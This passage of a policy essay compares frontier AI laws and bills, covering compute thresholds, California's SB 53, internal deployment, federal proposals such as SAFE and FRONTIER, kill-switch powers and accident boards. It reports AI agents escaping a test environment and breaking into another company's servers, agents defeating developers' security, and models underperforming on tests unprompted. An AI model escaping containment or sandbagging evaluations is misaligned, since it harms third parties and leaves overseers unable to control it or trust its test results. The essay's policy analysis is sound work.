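| Today | 10²⁶ | On the line | Yes |
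| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

At this rate, the computing needed to train a model with the same capability falls below the EU's lower threshold after about 15 months. A threshold ten times stricter therefore covers that capability for little more than a year longer. If the original training run cost $100 million and the price of computing stayed the same, training a similar model would cost about $17 million after one year and $2.8 million after two.

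Sixfold is an average, so progress on a particular dangerous skill could be faster or slower. Developers could also spend their efficiency gains on larger and more capable models, which would keep the most advanced models above the threshold. Some companies may have done so in 2026, but Kaplan's disclosure shows that a leading developer did not have to.

To keep the threshold at a fixed level of capability, legislators would have to divide it by six every year. After two years, the law would cover companies with a few million dollars to spend, including many far behind the frontier.

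Even defining training computation is difficult. SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It does not specify whether to count the computation that another model used to produce training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this question and several others, such as how to count a run that fails halfway and restarts. A company close to the threshold could choose whichever answer keeps its model below it.

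A better measure might replace computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set limits using a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees it can help forecast a model's strength. But it does not capture skills the model learns later through reinforcement learning, such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A threshold based on loss alone could therefore miss some of the skills that most worry regulators.

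### What still applies below the threshold

Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold. However, most of the duties apply only to frontier models, so they do not cover the company's models below the threshold, no matter how capable those are.

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it cover a smaller model from the same company? |
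|---|---|
| Safety framework | No |
| Public report at release | No |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Incident reports | The law encourages them but does not require them |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for any general-purpose model with catastrophic risk |

If the company has never trained a model above the threshold, even the whistleblower rules don't apply to it. When they apply, they cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer with other duties who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

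This gap may have had little practical effect so far, since developers have their own reasons to publish safety reports on important models. But if a company stopped publishing them, the attorney general could not penalise it for omitting a report the law does not require.

To keep SB 53's definitions up to date, California's Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. But the department cannot make the changes itself, so the legislature would have to amend the law each time. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, so it is better equipped for the pacing problem described in the first section.

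### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that laws cover companies based on their spending instead of their models. Their sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The company would have to manage and disclose the risks of all its frontier work, including how it trains, stores and uses its models.

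They compare frontier developers to banks. Governments regulate the bank itself because it can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by changing how it operates. Regulating each product makes more sense for medicines, which stay much the same after they leave the factory. Frontier developers are closer to banks because they constantly update their models and combine them with other software. New York's choice of a financial regulator fits this approach, although its law still relies on a compute threshold.

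A company-based law would also cover dangers that do not come from any single large model. A thief might steal the method for training a powerful model, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. Hundreds of small models working together might do something none could do alone. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover, yet it outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming.

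One objection is that a company could split into smaller ones to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide. This seems right, since SB 53 already counts affiliated companies' revenue toward its $500 million threshold.

The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities will spread to companies far below $1 billion. In the calculation above, a $100 million model costs under $3 million to reproduce after two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if this happens, and say they have no very good answer for the companies behind the frontier. They still think the leading companies would need special rules, because new dangers would appear there first.

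Company-based regulation thus closes the gap that Kaplan's disclosure exposed, but not the one that opens when other developers catch up. California could close much of the first gap with a small amendment extending SB 53's duties to every general-purpose model that a frontier developer trains. Replacing the revenue test with a spending test would also help, because a well-funded company can train a dangerous model long before it has $500 million in sales.

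### Models that never leave the company

Kwon and Casper examined how EU and state laws treat internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company. This use can be riskier than a public release because employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards and comply with any request. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training another model.

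The laws address internal use, but it is unclear when their duties begin. SB 53 and RAISE both require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The EU's AI Act probably covers a model that a company puts into a system for its own use. Kwon and Casper reach this conclusion by combining several provisions, and key boundaries remain untested.

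Periodic reports are also poorly suited to a model that changes every day. Suppose a developer assesses an internal model in January. In February, it trains the model on the company's own code, connects it to more tools and lets it direct other models. Each change looks minor, so none meets the developer's own test for a new disclosure. By the time the next quarterly summary is due, the model may be able to do far more than the version assessed in January.

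The hardest problem is getting information about models used only inside a company, because customers and outside researchers can't see them misbehave as they can with public models. California and New York receive summaries of the company's risk assessments but not the underlying test results, and they can't independently verify the summaries. The EU requires a detailed report on a model when the developer puts it on the market, but for an internal model, officials mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety process. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator has inspectors working at power stations.

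New York's register is a partial solution. Officials can learn from it which companies to ask, but not which internal models those companies have or what the models can do. To learn about internal models, both states therefore still depend on the developer's honesty or on an employee who speaks up, and only California's law gives that employee special protection.

### Is there any sign of an effect?

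So far there is little public evidence that these laws have changed what developers do. CSIS observes that the successful state bills were modest ones that resembled existing industry practice. Many developers had safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the fact that a developer has one in 2026 does not show that the law worked. Better evidence would be a developer delaying a release because of a legal duty, or being penalized for breaking a promise.

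The effects of SB 53 are also hard to see because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents each year. This will show how many reports the office reviewed, but may not show whether anyone acted on them.

Weak enforcement is common across AI governance. A 2026 comparison scored 21 laws, voluntary codes and company policies on how they handled eight areas of risk. Only 2% of the 168 pairings of document and risk, or about three, had specific provisions backed by enforcement, and nearly all of these were in EU law. The figure shows that much of the apparent activity consists of promises, though it somewhat exaggerates the problem because many of the documents were voluntary by design and some of the risks, such as economic disruption, are outside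 the purpose of a frontier safety law.

California's government has concluded that SB 53 is not enough. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, as well as AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security.

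The resulting recommendations came out in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards itself and require independent testing from training through deployment. The state should also have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident. Hadfield, who proposed the national registry, was one of four outside experts who advised on the report.

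These powers would address several of the gaps in SB 53, including the lack of any provision on who can stop a model that a company has not released. They would also revive the shutdown requirement from SB 1047 in a stronger form, since the state could order the shutdown. But the legislature would first have to grant the powers, and California would need staff who can tell a real emergency from a false alarm. The Frontier Model Division could have been hiring such staff for the past two years, but legislators cut it from SB 1047 in 2024.

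## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 for a US regulator

California's experts want the state to be able to shut down a model, but one state is poorly placed to control companies that sell worldwide. Members of Congress have proposed federal bodies with similar powers. Their bills differ on who should test a model, how early, and whether a bad result should block the model.

### Testing by the Energy Department

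In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, two years after they announced their licensing framework. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's weights, code and training data. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. Over a year, that would be at least $365 million, or about 3.7% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, which is far heavier than California's penalty.

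But the bill doesn't require models to pass any test, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed them all. The department would inform Congress by testing models for loss of control and for use as a weapon, and within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would also have to work out options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In effect, the bill would create something like Hadfield's registry, with model testing added.

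The Energy Department is a sensible place for such a laboratory. Judging whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work requires access to secret material, and the department's staff already work with such material and design nuclear weapons. But the department would hold copies of the country's most valuable models, which foreign spies would want to steal. It would also have a conflict of interest, because it promotes AI. Since November 2025 it has run the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme to speed up science with AI. The Atomic Energy Commission, one of the department's predecessors, had the same kind of conflict.

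### How one draft led to FRONTIER

The bills of late 2026 all place the regulator in the Commerce Department. One of them began as a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June. The draft would have created federal oversight in exchange for the states giving up some of their own laws. It would have established CAISI in law, where previously CAISI had existed only at the Commerce Secretary's discretion. CAISI would have licensed outside auditors to look for safety problems at frontier developers. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a developer that failed to report a hazard its auditor had found would have faced a penalty of $1 million per violation.

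In exchange, the draft would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the override was broad enough to make the draft harmful on balance. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, also campaigned against overriding state laws.

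Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part of the draft about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed this as unusually fast for Congress. The bill divides developers into tiers, with heavier duties for the higher ones. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The higher tiers depend on how much a company and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. The June draft had instead used revenue of more than $500 million.

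By switching from revenue to spending, the bill fixed one weakness of California's law, but it still relied on a compute threshold to decide who counted as a frontier developer. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Trahan says the two are still talking. Republicans and industry had wanted one national rule in place of many state ones, so the bill may have lost its Republican support by dropping the override, though neither Trahan nor Obernolte has said so.

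### MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER Act

Two stronger proposals followed within a fortnight. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. The table also includes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

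| | Risk Evaluation Act | MONITOR | SAFE | FRONTIER (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Energy Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | The department | Outside auditors | Government evaluators working inside the company | Outside auditors |
| When a release is lawful | Once the developer takes part in testing | Once the regulator approves | Once the model meets federal standards, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks it | Unless the government blocks the model as dangerous |

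MONITOR is a licensing law of the kind Altman proposed in 2023, and the general objections to licensing apply to it. Hashim and colleagues note that it would also formalise what the Trump administration has been doing without a statute since June. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, so auditors would have none to judge developers against.

SAFE does have a pass mark. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer also want civil penalties, compulsory safety frameworks and incident reports, according to a statement by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A developer would be liable if its model did something unintended to a third party. The statement calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules.

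### One model under four bills

Suppose that Larkspur, the invented company from the section on licensing, trains a new model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In March, its engineers start using the model to design and run experiments for the next one. Larkspur plans to start selling the new model in September. For now, assume that every duty in each bill is already in force.

**March, internal use.** Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a model counts as deployed only when someone outside the developer's custody gets access. The Energy Department could demand Larkspur's weights and test them, but it could not stop the engineers from using the model in the meantime. MONITOR requires approval before release, so Larkspur would not need it yet. Under FRONTIER, auditors might learn about the model. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* has a stated purpose that covers development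 as well as deployment, and it required continuing risk assessments. But Larkspur would not have to meet a federal standard before it began using the model internally.

SAFE is much stricter at this stage. Government evaluators would already be working at Larkspur and would test the model before the engineers could use it. If the model fell short of the standard, Larkspur would have to fix it first. The regulator could also require people, not only the model, to review the experiments.

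In June, AI agents running on Larkspur's model break out of a test environment and into another company's servers. Nobody is hurt. California did not require OpenAI to report a very similar incident in 2026. Under SAFE, the other company could hold Larkspur liable, and the Commerce Secretary could halt the model if the danger were serious and immediate. FRONTIER also includes incident reporting. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the OpenAI incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's original sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the incident would give the Energy Department a useful example, but the department would have no power to act on it.

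**At release in September**, Larkspur may sell the model under the Risk Evaluation Act regardless of the test results. Under FRONTIER it may go ahead unless the government blocks it. Under MONITOR it has to wait for approval, and under SAFE it has to wait for a second round of tests.

The bills' requirements differ more in March than in September, and the March differences may matter more. By September the model has spent six months helping to design its successor, which could be more dangerous than the model officials are being asked to approve. A law that applies only at release would let Larkspur train that successor before seeking approval for the current model.

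### Who should do the testing

SAFE would use government evaluators, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private ones. Andrew Freedman is the head of Fathom, which promotes private verification. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues that competing private verifiers can keep up better than fixed rules, provided that they are accountable for real outcomes and the government can rely on them.

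The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) is less sure about private assessors. It was commenting on a different plan, for testing before release, but its argument also applies here. With only about five frontier developers to test, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. The institute also warned that a testing requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

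Staff numbers are a serious problem for SAFE. CAISSI could pay about 50 people at the top British salary, which is only ten at each of the five companies. Congress would need to multiply the budget, which would be easy enough to afford but is politically uncertain.

Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to share its views. Boeing's representatives at least partly did, but Boeing paid them. SAFE's evaluators would work for the government, like the inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts at power stations. The commission reassigns those inspectors after seven years at most, to keep them from getting too close to the operator. An AI company changes faster than a power station, so a shorter limit might be better, though evaluators would then leave just as they had learned how the company works.

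### A legal limit on the growth of capabilities

SAFE would let the testing centre require a company to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, a power that no earlier bill included. The centre could also require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues interpret this as enough to ban fully automated AI research.

The idea has supporters inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office cites the statement as the reason for a more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors without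 people.

The regulator could, for example, let one measure, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, double only once a year. A developer whose models double every eight months would reach the limit in August and have to wait until January. It could use those four months for safety research. After three years, the limit would allow an eightfold increase, compared with about 23-fold without the limit.

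A developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. In that case, a limit on capabilities would not prevent the breach, and the regulator would have to decide what Larkspur may do with a model that already exists. Larkspur would also have a reason to seek a low score on the official test. It could run the test with too little computation, or choose training methods that improve every skill except the one tested. Some models have also underperformed on tests without anyone instructing them to.

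Limits on inputs avoid part of this problem because officials can check them beforehand. Companies have to book computing well before they use it, and large data centres are hard to hide. But better algorithms raise capability without more computing, so models could keep improving under a fixed limit on computation. The input that matters most for runaway progress may be the model's own research work. A rule that people must choose and approve each experiment would limit that work more directly, unless approval became a formality, which could happen if an engineer had to approve 500 experiments a day and had less than a minute for each.

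The obvious objection is foreign competition. Suppose foreign developers are six months behind and double their models' abilities every eight months, while American ones may double theirs only once a year. The American lead starts at three quarters of a doubling and shrinks by half a doubling each year, so it disappears after 18 months. This calculation somewhat overstates the danger, because followers copy much from the leader and would probably slow down too. It also assumes that the limit never changes, although the regulator could relax it as rivals caught up. Still, a permanent national limit would be hard to defend without an agreement with China, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort partly for that reason.

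The case for a temporary limit on one dangerous activity is stronger. If Larkspur's model started to improve its successor in ways its engineers could not understand, a two-month pause would shorten a six-month lead by a third but might give them time to find out what had happened. No other bill would let officials order such a pause before a release.

### What an 18-month delay means

The Commerce Secretary would get SAFE's emergency power almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this the bill's biggest problem.

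If Congress passed SAFE on 1 July 2027, most duties would begin on 1 January 2029, three weeks before the end of the current presidential term. Britain's AI Security Institute has reported that model capabilities in some areas are doubling every eight months. At that rate, models would be almost five times as capable on those measures when the duties began as when the bill passed. A developer that releases a new model every three months would have released six in that time. If algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, any compute threshold written into the bill would be out of date before developers had to comply with it.

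The delay is partly there because officials need time to hire evaluators, consult the public and write standards that will survive in court. Standards written in a hurry might be worse than none. The emergency power is meant to cover the delay, but officials can use it only after learning of an emergency, and the evaluators who would notice one would not yet be inside the companies. The government would be in much the same position as in June 2026, when it acted within days on a tip from Amazon and could not show that the danger was real.

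Congress could reduce the problem by staggering the dates. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill can give the Energy Department only 90 days to start testing because nobody has to agree on a standard first. SAFE could likewise send evaluators into companies and require incident reports after three months, with the standards and the limits on growth coming later. The evaluators would then have more than a year of experience when they helped write those rules.

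SAFE does not override state laws, so the duties in California, New York and Illinois would continue through the 18 months. If a bill instead overrode state laws on the first day and imposed its own duties 18 months later, companies would have fewer obligations in between than they have now.

### A switch, and a ban

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a narrower power. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

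A chatbot on a company's own servers more or less has an off switch already. Anthropic turned Fable 5 off worldwide on the evening it received the government's letter. The duty would matter more for agents that run on customers' machines, or for a model that has copied itself elsewhere. It could not stop people from running weights they have already downloaded. Throttling may be the most useful part of the bill, because hospitals and banks increasingly depend on these models, so an official may hesitate to switch one off completely.

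The bill would give the government legal power and speed, but little new information or expertise. Homeland Security would need someone to tell it that a model was out of control, so the bill would work better alongside SAFE than in place of it.

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in September with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A department whose main task is to enforce a ban has less reason to promote the industry than Commerce or Energy has. It would still have to decide how close a given model is to superintelligence, which requires the same tests and scarce experts as the other bills.

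### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Anthropic also drafted a bill. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. According to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), the department would then have to ask a judge to block the model. The bill would also override some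 state laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The June order partly supports him, because Commerce could get Fable 5 withdrawn without a judge's approval or proof of a minimum amount of harm. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed only a few minor flaws. If so, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the model would have stayed on sale under Anthropic's draft. That is a fault only if the June order was right, and on the public evidence it probably was not. People who fear secret and unlimited government discretion should see some value in requiring a judge. It is also unclear whether the draft would stop officials from using export controls.

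I think the word "imminent" is the worse problem, and it has little to do with the June order. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people would cause 1,000 deaths on average, but a judge might well find the risk neither foreseeable nor imminent. The department also could not do much about Larkspur in March, because speeding up AI research is not on the list of dangers. By the time it led to a danger on the list, the model responsible might be two generations newer than Larkspur.

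Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. The draft was specific enough for others to find its faults. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

OpenAI's position is less clear. Altman asked for licensing in 2023. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation, and later that year Altman said that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. At the start of December 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control. That is compatible with almost any of the bills in this section, including one that gives no power to block a model.

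### An industry-run regulator on the FINRA model

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a different design, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. A plan backed by the US Treasury uses the same model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body funded by its industry that makes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision.

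Federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, which writes rules for them, examines their books, and can fine, suspend or expel them. More than 3,000 firms pay its costs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A firm that loses its appeal to the SEC can go to court.

For AI, the main attraction of a private body is that it could hire experts more easily, because it isn't bound by government pay scales. If five developers each paid $40 million a year, it would have $200 million, twenty times CAISI's allocation, and could compete for engineers whom a government laboratory can't afford. It could also change a rule faster than Congress can, and a president would find it harder to pressure than a cabinet department. Rival developers who want to slow down together could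 agree to do so under government supervision, which might protect them from antitrust law.

The difference in the number of members weakens the comparison with FINRA. No single brokerage firm matters much to FINRA's budget, and thousands of firms have an interest in catching the few that cheat. If an AI body had five members, each would supply a fifth of the money and know that it might be investigated next. The five might also agree on rules that suit them all but would be expensive for a sixth company to follow.

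FINRA also failed to catch Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a member. Its examiners visited the brokerage regularly while he ran one of the largest frauds in history. FINRA later pointed out that he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business outside its jurisdiction. An AI body whose rules covered only public releases could miss Larkspur's internal model in the same way. The SEC also missed the fraud despite receiving detailed warnings about Madoff, so a public regulator would not have been enough either.

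In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power on its own. A similar body for AI would probably need a federal agency to confirm its order before it could permanently block a model.

The main difficulty is that AI has no equivalent of the SEC, which supervises FINRA. FINRA works, to the extent that it does, because the SEC has thousands of staff and can investigate firms itself. Unless Congress created a similar agency for AI, the supervisor would presumably be something like CAISI, which has a small budget and no power to overrule anybody. An industry body could supply a public regulator with expertise and save it a lot of routine work, but without a public regulator, the body's rules would amount to more voluntary commitments.

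### Where the bills stand

Opponents of new regulation continue to object. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, said the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. That is a fair worry about any scheme that lets outsiders see a developer's unreleased work, although a company that trusts cloud suppliers and contractors with its secrets can presumably find a way to trust an inspector. In March the White House advised Congress not to create a new rulemaking body, and in June Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

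By early December, a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state laws. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare contains that exchange.

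None of the bills in this section was law on 4 December 2026. SAFE was a discussion draft, which Targeted News Service dates to 2 December, and MONITOR was one day old. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, including the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the original FRONTIER Act, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, but to enact a bill they will need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. So far Maloy is the only Republican to put her name to any of the three newest proposals.

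## Standing review boards and outside auditors

Congress may take years to pass one of these bills, if it passes any. In the meantime, six AI companies have promised the White House that each will hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Some researchers also want a standing review board, a permanent panel that examines risky work before it goes ahead or investigates accidents. Most boards and auditors cannot order anyone to stop, so their value depends on what they can find out and whether anyone acts on it.

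### A committee that reviewed experiments in advance

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried about creating a dangerous new microbe, and in July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments. That October, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

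The committee's first members were mostly scientists, but the NIH later enlarged it to 25 members and drew about a third from other fields, such as law and ethics. Researchers had to describe a planned experiment, and the committee advised the NIH's director on whether to allow it and how secure the laboratory had to be. The guidelines of 1976 banned some experiments and left much of the routine checking to committees at each university. As evidence of safety accumulated, the NIH relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no national review.

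The committee's influence came from the NIH's power to stop funding institutions that broke the rules. The NIH withdrew grants from Martin Cline, who tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval. Companies that took no NIH money could ignore the committee, though many followed the guidelines.

The committee was much worse at learning what happened after an experiment began. In 1999, an 18-year-old volunteer named Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial. The NIH then asked about similar trials, and researchers disclosed 691 serious adverse events. They had previously reported only 39 of them.

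A similar committee for AI could review dangerous experiments instead of whole models. A developer that wanted to test an agent's hacking skills, for example, would first have to describe how it would keep the agent away from other people's computers. Experts can judge such a plan more easily than they can judge whether a general-purpose model is safe. But frontier developers don't depend on public grants, so the government would need another way to make them comply, such as tying compliance to eligibility for federal contracts. A developer may also run thousands of tests a day, so the committee would have to set rules for types of test and leave the routine ones to somebody inside the company, as the NIH did with universities.

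### Boards that investigate accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Congress took it out of the Transportation Department in 1975 because the board often had to criticise the department's agencies, including the FAA.

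The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, and it takes charge of wreckage and flight recorders. Engineers from the manufacturer and the airline help investigate, but their lawyers may not take part. Federal law bars anyone from using the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies one less reason to hide things from it. The board usually publishes its first facts within about a month and its conclusions after a year or two.

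The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can only recommend changes. By its own count, regulators and companies adopt more than four fifths of its recommendations, but adoption can take more than a decade. In July 1996, a fuel tank on a Boeing 747 exploded near New York, killing all 230 people on board. That December, the NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require changes to make fuel tanks less flammable. The FAA issued the rule in 2008.

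The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to do the same for hacking. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security ran it. It had up to 20 members, a mix of federal officials and security experts from private companies. The board couldn't force anyone to give it evidence.

It still produced a very critical report on Microsoft in April 2024. Hackers linked to China had obtained one of the company's digital signing keys and used it to read officials' email, including the Commerce Secretary's. The board called the intrusion "preventable" and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, then learned that it had no evidence for it, and corrected the statement months later, after the board repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft accepted responsibility and tied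 part of its executives' pay to security.

Microsoft cooperated, though, and a company with more to hide might not have. The board was also easy to get rid of, because it existed only by executive order and the administration did not need Congress's agreement. In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this one, while the board was investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. A statute gives the NTSB more protection, but President Trump still dismissed one of its members, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

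In 2016, years before ChatGPT, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested an AI version called the National Algorithms Safety Board, which would review plans for important systems, monitor systems in use and investigate their failures. The record of the two accident boards suggests that Congress should create such a board by statute, give it the power to demand evidence, and keep it out of any department that promotes AI.

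### Safety boards inside companies

Companies can also set up boards of their own. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a board of outside experts advising it on AI ethics. In 2019, the board advised against putting facial recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022, most members opposed a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas a few weeks later, Axon's chief executive announced plans for the drones anyway. The strongest power the members had was to resign, which they could do only once. Nine of them did, and the company paused the project.

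OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formal authority to delay a launch, and the company's leaders brief it on safety tests before major launches. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in 2024, its four members were all company directors, and its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. In an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025, OpenAI promised to preserve the committee's power to halt a release, so a public official now has some say if the company weakens that power.

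The committee works in private, which makes its record hard to judge. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but it is unclear whether the committee was involved. A committee like this also depends on managers to tell it about problems, and the employee who first notices one may be several levels below anyone who briefs the directors.

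### What a board could have added after the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and California did not require the company to report it. The Cyber Safety Review Board would have been an obvious choice to investigate the incident, but the government had dismissed its members eighteen months earlier.

The public has therefore had to rely mostly on leaks and on people with a stake in the answer. OpenAI published its own account of the incident. In late September, the New York Times, drawing on internal emails, reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the intrusion. Executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks, according to Duball's summary of the report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

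OpenAI also faces a class action in a California court over the intrusion. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI broke the state's computer fraud law and cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own. A court can force a company to produce documents, but only those relevant to the claim, and a settlement may keep them secret. The lawsuit also gives OpenAI a strong reason to say as little as possible until the case is resolved.

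A board with the NTSB's powers could have collected the agents' logs and the emails in the first weeks, and interviewed the staff who gave the warnings. It could then have settled whether executives knew of the weakness and went ahead anyway. The remedy depends on the answer. Developers need better methods of containment if nobody foresaw the escape, but better methods would not be enough if managers overruled staff who had foreseen it.

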